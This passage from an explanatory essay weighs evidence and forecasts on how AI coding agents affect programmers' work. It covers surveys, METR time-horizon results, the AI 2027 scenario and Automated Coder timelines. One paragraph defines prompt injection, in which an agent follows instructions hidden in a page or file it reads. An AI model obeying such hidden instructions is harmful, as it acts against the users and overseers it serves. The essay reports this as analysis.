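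But the employee doesn't have to read every change. They can limit how much money the program may pay out in an hour, release changes to a few customers first, and stop everything if the nightly totals don't match. A company that expects to pay for mistakes has a good reason to employ someone who can set up such controls. Of the three positions, this one depends least on how good agents become, but it is also the least useful to a student deciding what to learn, because the accountable person could be an accountant instead of a programmer.

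### What practitioners report

In June 2026, senior engineers and executives held 40 informal sessions at a retreat in Engelberg, Switzerland. According to Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), they most often observed that agents produce code, tests and specifications far faster than anyone can check whether the results are trustworthy. But they also described teams whose programmers had become much faster while the time from idea to release hadn't improved, because the work was waiting for decisions and clear specifications. As in the 100-hour project, the slowest step may already be changing.

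Some of the checking is becoming automatic too. One team combined conventional code checkers with three AI judges, and the share of changes good enough to merge on the first attempt rose from roughly 60% to 80%.

The participants also worried that juniors would lose their apprenticeship if senior engineers worked only with agents. Thoughtworks suggests having several people work with an agent together and stopping at set points to check what everyone has learned. Participants agreed that somebody should own the harnesses around agents, but didn't agree on who.

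Two essays that O'Reilly Media published in November 2026 start from the same changes in programming. *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?* (Shah and Oram, 2026) opens with project maintainers' complaints about the burden that AI-assisted programming puts on them. *The Value of Human Expertise in The Software Factory* (Cox, 2026) opens with the observation that most developers now write less code by hand.

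Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries for its *Developer Survey 2026*. It asked respondents how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work, and 14,304 answered that question.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---:|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
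| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that trust in AI rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year, counting every answer that expresses any trust. That total includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work, so it depends heavily on which answers the survey offered. The 48% who trust AI with work they can easily verify is a more informative figure, but the safety of that trust depends on how well they can verify the work. Programmers in the experiment by Kaufman's team were confident while missing half the wrong assertions.

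Among developers who use AI for programming, 67% use it to write code in areas they know and 61% to debug, but only 20% to release, run or repair live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The last figure could be low because agents can't do that work well enough or because rules keep them away from live systems. Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and e-mail list, as Our World in Data points out, so the respondents aren't a random sample of developers.

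### Why both sides may be biased

Programmers would like the skills they spent years acquiring to remain valuable. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in a European survey with 15,729 responses, 82% of IT professionals said learning to code was still worthwhile. They know the work well, but they would also find it painful to say otherwise, and the survey's publisher, DevITJobs, advertises programming jobs. Thomas writes that he began his research frightened that his world was over and ended it reassured. His conclusion may still be right, but his initial fear is a reason to look for evidence besides his own experience.

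Financial interests can push predictions in the same direction. In its account of the retreat, Thoughtworks, which sells software consulting, identifies modernising old systems as the most defensible source of business. The podcast guests who insist on human ownership all work for companies that sell tools to software teams. Several practitioners at the retreat also pointed out that nobody in the room could cite data on how many faults human review catches. People had been defending the practice without such data, although the experiments on checking provide some.

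AI companies attract customers and investors if people believe that agents can replace expensive staff. Their employees may also sincerely overestimate what the agents do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) contrasts an April 2026 survey, in which Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI, with METR's trial, which implied a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks its own figure is too low, so the true speedup is probably between the two. Staff at AI companies have a stronger motive to overstate what agents can do, but they also have better information because they use models that the public hasn't seen.

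Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. OpenAI gains nothing by reporting that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's, and a veteran programmer gains little by saying that the days of writing code by hand are over.

### What AI supposedly couldn't do

In October 2023, AI could resolve hardly any of the real GitHub issues in the benchmark that Bhati describes. A developer could reasonably conclude that it could write a function but could not navigate a large codebase and change several files correctly. By May 2026, agents had translated the whole of Bun, so that limit clearly no longer applied.

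*Intelligence is not enough* (2023) recommends a talk by the engineer Bryan Cantrill on why AI was nowhere close to replacing people in engineering. That claim has held up three years later, as companies still employ engineers and total programmer employment is still growing slowly. A prediction that AI would stay poor at engineering tasks would have held up less well, since AI reviewers now find many of the bugs that people miss.

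Karpathy's complaints show how quickly coding agents' weaknesses can change. In October 2025, when asked what was holding agents back, he answered, "Actually making it work", according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. By April 2026, his main complaint was that agents' code was bloated and brittle even when it worked.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, used to think that nobody could solve prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page or file it reads. *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that he now thinks the problem may be solved. His change of mind removes a well-known reason for thinking that people would always have to watch agents, though one expert's opinion doesn't show that agents are safe.

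A prediction about long unattended tasks is still open. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025) thought it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. If the best models now have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and their 80% horizon is a fifth of that, the 80% horizon would take about 16 months to reach a month at the recent doubling rate. It would get there in early 2028, so the prediction could go either way.

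### Predictions of rapid replacement

Predictions of sudden change have often been wrong as well. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Google's figure for its own new code and GitHub's figure for pull requests were both still below 90%.

Product claims were even further ahead of what agents could do. *No Work for Coders* reports that in late 2024, Replit Agent, Devin and OpenHands were all presented as complete automated engineers. A few months later, METR estimated that one of the best available models had an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person about an hour.

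Greenblatt had also thought very fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, with the 50% horizon reaching 8 hours by August. GPT-5 fell well short of that. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours the following February, about six months late, which is too short a delay for a student to rely on when choosing a career.

The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. AI's contribution to speeding up work was 17% of what they had predicted, according to Second Thoughts, while benchmark scores and the AI companies' revenue came closer to the predictions.

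By November, the February verdict that the scenario's predictions were running slow had partly reversed. Following METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone who had dismissed the scenario in February because its predictions were running slow would have been wrong about its most important part, the speedup of AI research.

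### How forecasters changed their minds

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. METR's November results put it at about a working week, so the January forecast was probably too low and the March one too high, although the November results used a harder set of tasks and aren't directly comparable.

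Forecasters also misjudge how much the type of task matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports an earlier expectation that time horizons would be about 4 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks. They turned out to be around 20 times as long.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the three forecasters gave these dates, assuming that companies went as fast as they technically could.

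| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

One of their methods shows why the dates are so uncertain. They take the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If the speedup is now U, doubles in this sense every d months, and has to reach 20 for an Automated Coder, the wait is

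d × log₂(19 / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a speedup of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives a forecast of about 21 months, or May 2028. The date would be September 2027 with the speedup of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, and May 2029 with METR's 1.2. Disagreement about how much agents help programmers today therefore moves the forecast by 20 months on its own.

Other assumptions matter even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

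In November, all the project's forecasters moved their forecasts to 2027 for a harder milestone, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at nearly all tasks before 2028, which would include the best programmers. Lifland and colleagues had been badly surprised, since in August even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November at less than 4%.

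Cotra responded to the same METR assessment by calculating that progress would reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration kept compounding. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions and notes that many people remain sceptical. These forecasters read each other's work and relied on the same heavily redacted assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

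### Which claims have lasted

Claims that AI can't do a particular technical task have fared worst. Most of the limits described above lasted between six months and two and a half years. Claims that AI will replace programmers by a certain date have also fared badly, often because the people making them treated a gain on tests as a gain in everyday work. These few famous claims aren't a fair sample, though, because people remember the most embarrassing ones.

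The predictions that have held up best are about programmers' roles. Loukides predicted in *Don't quit your day job* (2023) that programming would change but not go away. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* (2025) rejected the idea that developers would soon lose their jobs to AI and described them as managers of digital workers. Programmers now manage agents, and their total employment hasn't fallen, although young developers have fared worse.

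These claims have survived partly because they are hard to refute. Even if nine in ten programmers lost their jobs and the tenth supervised a thousand agents, programming would still have changed without going away. O'Reilly Media, where Loukides worked, also sells books and courses to programmers.

A prediction is more useful if it includes a date and a result that would prove it wrong. Voss's claim that people will keep the work of finding out what users want could be tested with a yearly contest. Programmers and agents would each interview the same shop owners for an hour and build what they asked for, and the owners would choose between the results without knowing who had made them. If the owners preferred the agents' versions two years in a row, programmers could no longer count on agents being worse at this skill.
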